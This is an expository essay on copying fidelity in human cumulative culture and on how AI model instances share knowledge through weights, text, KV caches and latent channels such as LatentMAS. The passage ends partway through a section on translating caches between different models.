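# Copying fidelity and the remaining bottlenecks in knowledge sharing between AI systems

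## What is the claim that AI has removed the copying bottleneck?

People pass on knowledge by teaching and imitation, and every new learner has to acquire a skill afresh. A trained AI model is a file, so an operator can copy it as quickly as any other file of that size, and the copy has everything the original had. Some researchers and writers conclude that AI systems will escape a limit on human knowledge, which passes slowly and imperfectly from person to person. If they are right, AI systems could build on one another's discoveries much faster than people do, and technical progress would depend far less on how long it takes to train an expert.

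People easily underrate how hard it is to copy knowledge from one person to another, because so much of it seems to be written down already. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. Journals had published good information on how to build it, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody got the laser to work without first spending time in a laboratory that already had a working one. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) too high for the device to lase. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal framework holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and built the same thing in their own laboratories.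 Collins calls what they learned tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people use without putting it into words.

### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the best-known account of how know-how builds up over generations. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2022) describes how each generation starts from the previous generation's innovations, keeps the better modifications and drops the worse. This process can lead to tools and institutions that no generation could have produced alone. Tomasello calls this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only forwards.

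The human ratchet sometimes slips. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, whom an epidemic apparently struck in the 1820s. It killed the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered with the group in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), although the streams were full of char. The Polar Inuit remembered these tools but did not know how to make them, and in about forty years they did not work it out. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Their new kayaks resembled their teachers' large, broad boats, and the design took another half century to return to the small, sleek West Greenland type.

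Copying fidelity is the probability that a piece of knowledge survives a handover unchanged, or the degree to which it does. Among the Polar Inuit, the idea of a kayak survived the epidemic largely intact, but the method of building one was lost. A transmission bottleneck limits how much knowledge can pass from one holder to the next, or how accurately. In Greenland, the bottleneck was that a few elderly people had to live long enough to show someone else. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used formal models to argue that fidelity is what allows culture to accumulate.

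### What there is to copy in an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is essentially an enormous formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. A program sets these weights automatically during training. It feeds the model a stretch of text and compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, shifts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this with the next stretch of text.

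Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, stresses how different this is from ordinary programming. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he explains that people write the program that tells the network how to learn, but the finished system has "extracted its structure from the data". So nobody can open the file and read what the model knows, but a computer can duplicate the weights whether or not anyone understands them.

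Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already completed its main training, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset, such as legal contracts or one company's code. It changes the weights, so it produces a new file. Anyone who has the weights can do it.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, each with its own task, such as drafting a letter or looking for a bug. Each instance also has its own context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time, including instructions, supplied documents, and the results of the instance's earlier steps. The window is limited in size, and in ordinary use the weights stay fixed while an instance works.

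Copying a model's weights copies what it learned in training, but not what an instance found out afterwards. Suppose an instance spends a day finding out why a piece of software crashes. That discovery is in its context, not its weights, so a second instance started from the same weights a minute later doesn't have it. The discovery has to be shared another way, such as through saved notes or further training.

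### The claim at its strongest

Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract for a lecture, compares digital computers with a hypothetical analog machine that learns, as a brain does, by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits. Such a machine would need very little power, but its knowledge would be useless on any other hardware and would be lost when the machine failed. A newer machine could acquire that knowledge only by learning to mimic the older machine's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital computers use much more energy and need precise fabrication, but any number of them can run exactly the same model.

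Exact sameness then allows something that no school can offer. Take N copies of a model, all with the same weights *w*, and give each copy different data. Copy number *i* computes the change Δ*w*ᵢ that it would make to its own weights to absorb what it has seen. The copies exchange these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average:

*w*(new) = *w* + (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ) / N

Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each copy's weights reflect all N bodies of data, though it processed only one. Averaging makes sense because the copies started out identical, so a given weight does the same job in each and the changes proposed for it are comparable. Human brains don't have matching connections like this, so people have to rely on language to share what they know.

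In a podcast interview with Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted by CEOInterviews as *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average their weights. The abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, describes digital models as "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". For scale, the text of a long novel compresses to a few million bits, so one exchange would be as large as several hundred thousand novels. But each copy sends a number for every connection even when its data contained almost nothing new, so a trillion bits of weight changes may amount to very little learning.

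Developers do train large models in the way Hinton describes, spreading the data over many processors that hold the same weights and pool their changes. Hinton gives this as the reason systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a looser version from a 2023 conference: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". Hinton was contrasting this with the long labour of getting another person to understand quantum mechanics. The remark is true of copies that average their changes at every small step of training and so never drift apart, but not of instances at work with fixed weights. If copies learn separately for weeks before anyone tries to combine them, the result depends on the method of averaging.

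In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a bolder case about future AI. He imagines a company that fills every job, up to chief executive, with AIs that can do basically anything a human can. Firms today struggle to hire and train good people, but this firm would have to produce an outstanding engineer only once, and could then run a million copies "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Since the cost of training spreads over all the copies, the firm could afford to give them more expertise than a human could gain in a career, including several doctorates and a close knowledge of every system the company runs. It could also copy a whole team that works well together.

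This argument is strongest for tacit knowledge. Physicists had to travel to learn about the TEA laser because nobody had thought to write down where the capacitor went. If an AI had learned that detail in training, every copy would have it too, even if neither the AI nor its makers could have said that it mattered.

Patel also expects the automated firm to have a central model, "mega-Sundar", that keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they have learned. A human chief executive such as Google's Sundar Pichai, by contrast, sees a large company through filtered reports and dashboards. The crudest way to merge what the copies learn would be to average their weight changes. Patel suggests written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations (the numbers a model computes between input and output), or surgical edits that write a particular insight into the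 weights. Patel infers that copying and merging together would make cultural evolution much faster, since a population of millions would produce more innovations and perfect transfer would spread every one of them. Patel expects the firms themselves to evolve as well, citing the writer Gwern Branwen's observation that excellent corporations cannot clone themselves because they are made of people, and replying that AI firms could.

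Patel gives the whole picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. It is best read as a conditional, because the essay assumes AIs that match humans in every job and lists ways of merging without showing that any of them would work at that scale. Patel warns that a firm that plans everything internally can lose touch with reality unless profits and losses keep correcting it. Patel also suggests it may be wise to keep part of the bottleneck by leaving AIs talking in discrete tokens, the word-like units that language models read and write, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress "information into actual insight".

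### Three claims that need separating

In Patel's firm, the tacit knowledge of millions of copies gets "perfectly preserved, shared, and given due consideration". The phrase combines three different things. Preservation requires exact copies. Sharing requires a way to merge what the copies have learned when each has learned something different. Due consideration requires somebody or something to weigh all this material and act on it, and improvement speeds up only at that point.

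Digital storage allows exact copies, and an operator can check that two files match bit for bit. But the ability to copy models exactly does not provide a way to combine what they have learned. If a company makes a thousand copies of one model and fine-tunes each on a different trade, it can duplicate any of these specialists without loss, but it still has no model that knows all thousand trades. The same problem arises on a small scale when two colleagues edit separate copies of a document. Neither version contains all the changes, and some of the changes conflict.

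Even if merging works well, accumulation may not speed up. The thousand copies may have learned mostly the same things, one copy's mistake may spread to the others as faithfully as its discoveries do, or the work may be waiting on a clinical trial that can't be hurried. According to the entry on cumulative culture in OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, human culture improves only if learners preferentially keep the beneficial changes, for instance by copying whoever appears most successful. That is easy when success is visible, as with a working TEA laser, which could make the laboratory wall smoke. But when Collins moved on to studying gravitational-wave detectors, the scientists were still arguing about which detectors worked, and a flawless copy of every instrument would not have settled the argument. How much faster improvement would become after all such delays is a question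 for forecasts of AI progress and can't be inferred from how exact the copies are.

There is also evidence that knowledge can accumulate without accurate copying. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, arranged volunteers in chains and asked each to build a basket from everyday materials that would carry as much rice as possible. Some could imitate earlier builders or be taught by them, while others could only examine the finished baskets. Those who saw only baskets copied them rather loosely, but their chains improved carrying capacity as much as the others did, although teaching produced sturdier baskets. OECS cautions that such findings hold mainly for simple tools whose making a learner can infer from the design. Exact copying should therefore help most where the finished object or published description leaves out something essential, as with the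 TEA laser, and rather little where a capable newcomer could work out how to make the object by examining it, as with a basket.

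## Why does accurate copying matter, and what limits progress once it is solved?

Zwirner and Thornton's experiment, in which people built baskets for carrying rice, is a poor test of whether accurate copying matters, because people can work out the skill alone in half an hour of building. Besides the chains of builders, the experiment had ten people make six baskets each on their own, and they improved about as much as the chains did. The argument for accurate copying concerns knowledge that no single person could work out and that builds up over far longer than an experiment can last. A simulation can follow that process for thousands of steps.

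### Losing less

Lewis and Laland simulated a group's culture as a list of traits, which might be tools, techniques or customs. The group starts with two of ten possible simple traits. At each step, it invents another of the ten from scratch, combines two traits it already has, modifies a trait to make a new variant, or loses one. Every trait has a usefulness score. A combination scores about as high as the better of its two parts, a modified trait may score higher or lower than the original, and the group tends to lose its less useful traits first.

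The probabilities of the four events add up to one. Lewis and Laland tried many splits, with the probability of loss ranging from 0.2 to 0.7, and ran each split ten times for 5,000 steps. The simulation doesn't model copying directly, so they used loss as a proxy for fidelity. They based this on earlier modelling by Enquist and colleagues, which they confirmed, showing that the time a trait lasts in a population rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying. Slightly more accurate copying therefore makes traits last much longer, which gives people more chances to improve them or combine them with other traits.

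They combined the number, complexity and usefulness of each group's traits into one score for how cumulative its culture was. Taken alone, the rate of loss explained 75% of the variation in this score, the rate of combination 30% and the rate of modification 10%. These figures overlap because raising one rate means lowering another. Invention from scratch had no detectable effect. When losses made up more than half of all steps, groups went through periods with no culture at all. At exactly half, groups accumulated a little culture, and they accumulated much more when the loss rate was cut from 0.5 to 0.4.

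This result is partly arithmetic. A step can add at most one trait, and a loss removes one, so the list can't keep growing if more than half the steps are losses. Lewis and Laland anticipated a related concern, that less loss in their set-up automatically means more creativity. They ran a second set of simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and the four strongest effects were still loss itself or interactions that included it. But the threshold of 0.5 is specific to the simulation and doesn't show how accurate real copying has to be. Lewis and Laland note that no one has data on the typical fidelity of teaching, imitation or any other kind of social learning.

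Another reason invention did poorly is that nobody in the simulation can invent a complex trait in one step. Lewis and Laland defend this choice by arguing that there is little evidence of complex technology ever appearing that way. The source of new traits did affect the shape of growth. When larger cultures were assumed to change faster, at the same loss rate of 0.4, groups that relied heavily on invention levelled off, presumably because they ran out of things to invent, while groups that mostly combined and modified existing traits grew exponentially.

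Low loss also had a drawback when groups modified a lot, because they accumulated poor variants alongside good ones and no best approach took over.

### A toy model

The effect of fidelity is easier to see in a toy model, which is much cruder than Lewis and Laland's simulation but simple enough to work by hand. Suppose each item of knowledge survives from one generation to the next with probability *f*, whatever happens to the others. Its expected lifetime is 1 + *f* + *f*² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − *f*) generations. Suppose also that the population invents λ new items in every generation. A stock of *S* items loses (1 − *f*)*S* of them per generation, so it stops growing when that loss equals λ:

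*S* = λ / (1 − *f*)

With two inventions per generation (λ = 2) and an empty stock at the start, the numbers are as follows.

| Survival per generation, *f* | Expected lifetime in generations | Stock after 100 generations | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 127 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 190 | 2,000 |
| 1 | unlimited | 200 | no limit |

Raising fidelity from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts losses to a tenth and so multiplies the eventual stock by ten. At *f* = 1, nothing is lost and the formula no longer applies. The stock then grows by λ items every generation, and the only way to speed it up is to invent more. The benefit of perfect copying can take a long time to appear. In the column for 100 generations, perfect copying has built up only 5% more than copying that is 99.9% reliable.

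A constant supply of inventions is unrealistic, because people make new things largely out of old ones. Suppose each existing item also gives rise to *b* new ones per generation, on average. The stock then changes by λ + *bS* − (1 − *f*)*S* per generation. With *b* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.97, losses exceed the new items made from old ones, and the stock settles at 200. With *f* = 0.99, the new items exceed the losses, so the stock eventually grows by about 1% per generation, doubling about every 70 generations. A small improvement in fidelity can therefore turn a stock that has stopped growing into one that grows exponentially. Perfect copying would raise the growth rate to 2%, and only a higher *b* could raise it further.

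### Do people copy at all?

Both models treat knowledge as items that people either pass on or lose. Some anthropologists think this misdescribes most human culture. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) points out that a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog" but can't observe its meaning. The child has to work out from a few examples that the word covers all dogs, not just terriers, and doesn't cover cats. Likewise, a student taking notes will often correct a lecturer's spelling mistake instead of copying it. Claidière and his co-authors call this reconstruction.

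A tradition can stay stable despite inaccurate copying if people tend to reconstruct it in the same way. Children hear a range of shades called "red", but they share the same kind of colour vision, so they end up with much the same idea of a typical red. A form that people's changes tend to converge on is called a cultural attractor.

Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, accepts that people sometimes copy with high fidelity but argues that traditions can be stable without it. Morin compares this to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If someone copies a note and then keeps copying the latest copy, the sheet eventually turns solid black. The machine then copies it perfectly, and anyone who saw only those later copies would think the machine was working. Morin also observes that people who meet the same idea repeatedly, from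 different sources, can learn it reliably even if each encounter is error-prone. If Morin is right, the survival of a tradition doesn't prove that people copied it accurately.

That is a good argument about stability, but accumulation needs more than stability. The black sheet lasts because the machine has wiped out everything that was written on it. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, put the difference into a formula. A learner who watches what other people produce combines *m* observations with a prior hunch, which carries as much weight as *v* observations:

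estimate = (*m* × average observed + *v* × hunch) / (*m* + *v*)

Suppose, for illustration, that experts make spears two metres long, while newcomers have a hunch that one metre is about right and give the two lengths equal weight. The first newcomer makes spears of 1.5 metres, someone who learns from that newcomer makes them 1.25 metres long, and the experts' discovery is gradually lost as lengths move back towards the common hunch. Montrey and Shultz show that this kind of learning can spread knowledge but can't improve it over time, even when combined with individual learning. A learner who adopts the expert's own estimate, for instance because the expert explains it, keeps the discovery. They add that preservation probably matters far more than efficient refinement, since the more a population knows, the more it has to rediscover when transmission fails.

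Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, reply to the objection by considering what people are passing on. Retellings of Cinderella change the wording and keep the plot, so whether the story counts as copied or reconstructed depends on how closely one looks. But someone who gets nine of the ten steps of a Windsor knot right has a shapeless tangle, and can't tell from it how close they came. Acerbi and Mesoudi think most modern technology is like the knot, and that people therefore have to copy it faithfully. Experiments give this view some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, reports that laboratory groups are more likely to accumulate improvements when they can use teaching or language. It also reports that they can do so without understanding why an improvement works,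 as long as they copy selectively from whoever succeeds.

People can also copy and reconstruct at the same time. In *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021) had volunteers learn a short drum piece from a video. In one version, the player had slowed down and exaggerated the phrasing to help learners. Volunteers who watched this version kept the slow tempo but shifted the rhythm back towards the player's ordinary version, which they had seen once at the start.

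People may change a text even when they could copy it exactly. Sharing a Facebook post reproduces it perfectly, but some posts asked readers to copy and paste the text instead. According to a study that Acerbi and Mesoudi cite, the text then changed 11% of the time, and some of the changes were political. Among conservatives, a line saying that no one should die for lack of affordable health insurance came to say that no one should die because of government involvement in health care.

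The objection is therefore strong for stories and word meanings, but much weaker for technical knowledge that is counterintuitive or fails if one step is missing. Copying a file of AI weights requires no reconstruction, although an instance that reads another instance's notes still has to interpret them.

### The price of catching up

Even if copying is perfect, newcomers have to spend time learning what others know before they can add to it. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) argues that this learning takes longer as knowledge accumulates, and that the delay could eventually stop knowledge from accumulating further.

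Mathematics is Mesoudi's main example, because students learn it in roughly the order people discovered it. Between the ages of five and seven, British children learn basic arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars knew by about 2000 BC. They learn algebra between 11 and 14, and calculus, which dates from the late seventeenth century, between 16 and 18. Students don't learn measure theory, which dates from around 1900, until a master's degree, and by Mesoudi's account they learn nothing more recent at that level.

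Careers in research have also been starting later. Mesoudi cites an analysis by Jones of 294 scientists and inventors who won Nobel prizes or appeared in almanacs of technology. The age at which they were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. The decline in their output after 40 changed little, so the productive years were lost at the start of their careers, and Nobel winners were on average four years older when they finished their doctorates. This fits a growing burden of learning, though it doesn't show that the burden will ever become prohibitive.

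Mesoudi simulated where such a burden might lead, using generations of 100 people who each have 1,000 units of effort to use over a lifetime. People must learn traits in a fixed order. They first copy what the previous generation knew, which takes 5 units per trait, then use any remaining effort to try to discover the next trait, which takes 10 units per attempt, successful or not. Although copying introduces no errors, knowledge builds up for a while and then stops, because anyone who copies 200 traits has no effort left to discover the 201st.

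Adding people raises this ceiling only up to a point. When newcomers could take the best version of each trait from anyone in the previous generation, increasing the population stopped helping at around 100 people. By then, somebody had usually found the best version at every level, and extra people didn't increase how much any one person could learn. When newcomers instead copied everything the most accomplished person knew, the ceiling was lower because they copied that person's weaker ideas too. Mesoudi suggests Newton's alchemy as a real example of what an admirer might pick up this way.

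Lowering the cost of learning helps more. In another version of the model, both costs fall as knowledge grows, as they might with better instruments or the printing press. Knowledge then grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. It still levels off because Mesoudi assumes that learning a trait always costs at least one unit, so a learner with a budget of 1,000 units can never learn more than about 1,000 traits.

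The biggest gap between this simulation and real life is that it has only one line of knowledge. People specialise, and an engineer can use a result from chemistry without retracing the history of chemistry. Mesoudi acknowledges that combining separate lines is probably a major source of innovation and leaves it for future models. The ceiling is best seen as a limit on what one learner can take in, which a well-organised population can partly work around.

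Copies of an AI model avoid much of this problem, but they still have to take in one another's later findings, and the context window limits how much each can read.

### When anyone can copy everything

A series of programming contests shows what people do when copying is exact and takes almost no effort. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012 for users of its MATLAB programming language. Each contest set a single problem of a kind (called NP-complete) for which no program could find the exact answer in the time available, so there was always room for improvement.

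As soon as the organisers scored an entry, its code, score and author's username became public. Anyone could then copy the code, alter it and submit the result. From 2004 the organisers kept entries hidden for the first two days of each contest, and Miu and colleagues left those days out of most of their analysis. The average contest drew about 120 people and 2,400 entries, with 47,967 entries across all contests. Contestants competed mainly for reputation, since the prize was something like a T-shirt.

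Contestants copied heavily. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading entry at the time. Scores improved in every contest, and the best solution was on average 40 times better than the first. Perfect copying let every contestant match the best code so far, but most attempts to improve on it failed, and only about 6% of entries beat the current leader.

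Miu and colleagues divide the attempts into tweaks, which made small changes to the leading entry, and leaps, which differed greatly from it. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, and by 16 to one among entries that took the lead. Leaps usually did badly, sometimes extremely badly, but those that took the lead improved the score about 11 times as much as tweaks that did. On those averages, leaps made up one in 17 of the entries that took the lead but produced about two-fifths of the total improvement.

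Copying also let contestants combine more ideas than any of them could have gathered alone. A typical entry took its code directly from about three recent entries, but its lines could be traced back to an average of 49 original entries. Successful entries contained code first written by 19 different people. This fits Lewis and Laland's simulation, in which combination was important. It also suggests a way around Mesoudi's ceiling, because a contestant could reuse a block of working code without learning everything that had gone into it.

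Accumulation was unusually easy in these contests because the task never changed and everyone could soon see from an automatic score which entry was best. Miu and colleagues also didn't measure how fast scores would have risen without copying, so the fortyfold improvement isn't an estimate of what copying contributed.

Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) studied the 1,964 participants in the same contests in a follow-up paper, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*. Contestants who always went their own way hardly ever took the lead, and those who only made close copies rarely did. The most successful contestants sometimes submitted near-copies of the leading entry and sometimes submitted quite different code. Reputation also mattered, since contestants copied past leaders, even those from other contests, more than the scores of those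 leaders' entries would explain.

This copying narrowed the range of ideas. The number of distinct lines of code in circulation, relative to the size of the contest, fell by about 14% with each additional tenth of the entries. Populations settled on one type of solution for long stretches, and not necessarily the best one. Miu and colleagues describe how this can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. The leading entry already contains many people's work, so making a small change to it is the safest choice, while a new approach that doesn't take the lead at once gets little of the attention it would need to become competitive. Identical copies of an AI model might be even more prone to this, since they would start with much the same ideas.

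## What can one AI instance copy to another without loss?

The MATLAB contestants could copy one another's code perfectly, but not the thinking behind it. AI instances have more ways to share what they know. An operator can copy a model's weights, and instances can exchange code, files and notes. An instance can also pass on its KV cache, its internal record of the text it has already processed. If the receiver is a different kind of model, an operator can train it to reproduce the sender's outputs, a method called distillation.

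| What passes between instances | What the receiver must already have | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Software for that type of model, and enough memory | Nothing, unless the operator rounds the numbers |
| Code and files | Programs and permissions to run or open them | Reasons and know-how that nobody wrote down |
| Stored text | The language, some background knowledge, and room in the context window | Whatever the writer left out |
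| KV cache | The same weights, or a trained translator | Nothing between identical models, apart from rounding; some detail in translation |
| Outputs, through distillation | The capacity to learn from examples | Whatever the examples don't reveal or the student fails to learn |

### Weights

To use a copy of a model's weights, the receiver needs software that arranges the numbers in the same layers and splits text into the same tokens. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number:

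10¹² × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits = 2 terabytes

A network link running at 400 gigabits per second carries that in 40 seconds.

People talk far more slowly. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. They estimated the information per syllable from how hard the next syllable is to guess, which gave 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, and multiplied this by the number of syllables per second. Every language came to about 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out the trillion weights would take about 13,000 years.

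The link is about ten billion times faster than speech, but it doesn't deliver ten billion times as much useful knowledge. A model with random weights fills the same two terabytes and contains no useful knowledge. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves the file, often with little effect on the model's answers, so many of the bits contribute little. And a few bits can be very useful to a listener who already understands the subject. "Hang the capacitor close to the top electrode" is roughly 80 bits and takes about two seconds to say, and it might have saved a laser builder a trip to another laboratory.

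Sending a model's weights over the network is often the quickest part of copying them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the good attempts. Developers typically run the attempts on separate processors, which need updated weights as training goes on. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 gigabytes after every training step. The network transfer takes only about 0.7 seconds, but the whole update takes 15 to 18 seconds because the system also has to gather the weights, convert them to another layout and load them. The system never sends another table of about 100 gigabytes because each receiver keeps its own copy.

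*fabric-lib* (2025) reports updating models of up to a trillion weights in 1.3 seconds, with each training processor writing its share directly to the processors that need it. Older systems can take minutes at that size. Although a single copy takes little time, training repeats these transfers often, and *WeightBridge* (2026) describes communication as a growing bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

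### Why exact copies can behave differently

Two instances with identical weights can still answer the same question differently. Their contexts may differ, and the software usually draws each next token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes for every possible token.

Answers can vary even if the software always takes the most probable token, because computers round their sums and the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, because each sum rounds back down. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 101. In a model, the order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of users' requests the processor is handling together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as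 the largest source of unpredictability. Willison (2025) quotes the same diagnosis from a paper by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the problem isn't limited to graphics processors. The company's remedy is to do the sums in a way that doesn't depend on the batch size.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens an instance picks. Each instance then continues from its own words, and the two texts diverge.

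Operators also sometimes reduce precision on purpose. The system in *fabric-lib* takes 16-bit weights from the training processors and delivers 8-bit weights to the processors that run the model. The deployed instances therefore have slightly less precise weights than the trained model.

### Code, files and text

A program can be copied as exactly as a set of weights and is usually much smaller. The receiver needs the right software, data and permissions to run it, but doesn't need to understand it. Code can therefore carry know-how that nobody has explained, as if the laser builders had shipped a finished laser instead of a circuit diagram. But a program rarely records why its author rejected the alternatives, so an instance that changes it may repeat old mistakes.

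Stored text also copies exactly, but it contains only what the writer put into words. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication between language models, calculates that a token chosen from a vocabulary of *V* possibilities conveys at most log₂*V* bits, or about 15 to 17 bits in practice. The hidden state behind that choice, the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next, has a raw capacity thousands of times greater. It can reflect which other words were plausible and how uncertain the choice was. Most of that information is lost when the software picks a token.

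As with weights, raw capacity is a poor guide to useful content here, and Liu notes that a message can contain many tokens. People can also read and check text, and models of any design can use it. The main drawbacks of text are that the sender has to write it token by token, the receiver has to process it again, and each round of summarising may lose something.

### Handing over a KV cache

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. When it reaches a new token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares this with the keys of the tokens so far. It then adds up their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query well:

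output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ, with *a*ᵢ proportional to exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *q* is the query, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

After one instance reads a long report, the operator can copy its key-value cache to a second instance with the same weights, which can then answer questions as though it had read the report itself. The cache is much larger than the text. According to *Think Before You Speak* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. That makes 73,728 numbers per token, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each, compared with about 17 bits for the token itself. A report of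 10,000 tokens produces a cache of about 1.5 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in 0.03 seconds.

Although this cache is large, it contains only information that was already in the report and the weights. Any copy of the model could recompute it from the text, so the receiver saves time but learns nothing extra. A cache adds information only if the sender computed it from material that the receiver doesn't get, such as an image, a private document or reasoning that the sender never wrote down.

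### What LatentMAS proves

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentMAS, a system that lets model instances share reasoning without writing it out. In one version, four instances of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. A model normally turns its last hidden state into a token and reads that token back in. LatentMAS instead adjusts the hidden state to resemble an ordinary input and feeds it straight back. After a few dozen such steps, the instance passes on its KV cache from every layer, and the next instance places it in front of its own.

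Their information-preservation theorem concerns the handover. It states that an instance given the cache produces the same output as it would if it processed the previous instance's outputs directly. The proof goes up the layers one at a time. Let *h* be a layer's output when the receiver uses the cache, and *h*′ its output when the receiver computes everything afresh. Both routes start from the same current input, and the keys *K* and values *V* are the same because the same model computed them from the same material. Attention depends only on the query, keys and values, so for each layer *l*:

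if *h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ = *h*′⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, *K*⁽ˡ⁾ = *K*′⁽ˡ⁾ and *V*⁽ˡ⁾ = *V*′⁽ˡ⁾, then *h*⁽ˡ⁾ = *h*′⁽ˡ⁾

Equality in the first layer therefore carries through to the last.

The theorem assumes that both instances have the same weights and that both routes present the same material in the same order, since a token's keys and values in the higher layers depend on what came before it. It also ignores rounding. Under those conditions, the handover loses nothing. But the theorem doesn't show that the reasoning in the cache is correct, that the receiver uses it, or that a written message would have done worse.

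A second theorem compares the capacity of hidden states and text. It assumes that each number in a hidden state encodes a separate feature as present, absent or reversed. A state with 4,096 features then has 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible settings, and matching that number of possibilities takes about 377 tokens of text. This again counts possible messages, and a model may use very few of them.

Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming, Zou and colleagues report average gains of 13.3% to 14.6% for LatentMAS over a single model. Much of that came from teamwork, because teams that communicated in text also beat the single model. LatentMAS beat those teams by an average of 2.8% in the four-role version and 4.6% in a version with specialists and a summariser, and was about four times as fast in both. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, instances that reasoned in text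 but passed on caches scored 90.1% on school mathematics, compared with 92.3% for the all-text team. They also did worse on medical questions and programming. These results suggest that passing on caches was not equivalent in practice to passing on text.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested what the receiver gets from a LatentMAS message by swapping it for one about a different problem. On competition mathematics, the original message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 percentage points. A message about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from the message's information about the problem being solved. With Qwen3-8B, the original message added 10 points and the wrong one added 8.1. Receiving a message may change how the receiver works even when the contents are irrelevant. The samples were small, with 60 problems for one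 model and 40 for the other, and the study did not compare latent messages with text.

Newer methods do better on some tasks. *J-Comm* (2026) reports 95.2% on competition mathematics with two Qwen3-8B instances, against 86.8% for LatentMAS.

### Translating between different models

Different models may have different numbers of layers, and keys and values of different lengths. Some pairs, such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, have caches of the same shape, and *Think Before You Speak* explores inserting one model's cache directly into the other. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, point out that a matching shape isn't enough, because each model learns its own way of representing things. A cache therefore generally has to be translated before a different model can use it.

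Within a family of models, the translator can be simple. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) predicted each number in the receiver's cache as a weighted sum of numbers in the sender's. On four of six model pairs, the receiver kept 73% to 98% of the accuracy it had when it read the text itself, but accuracy fell sharply on the other two.

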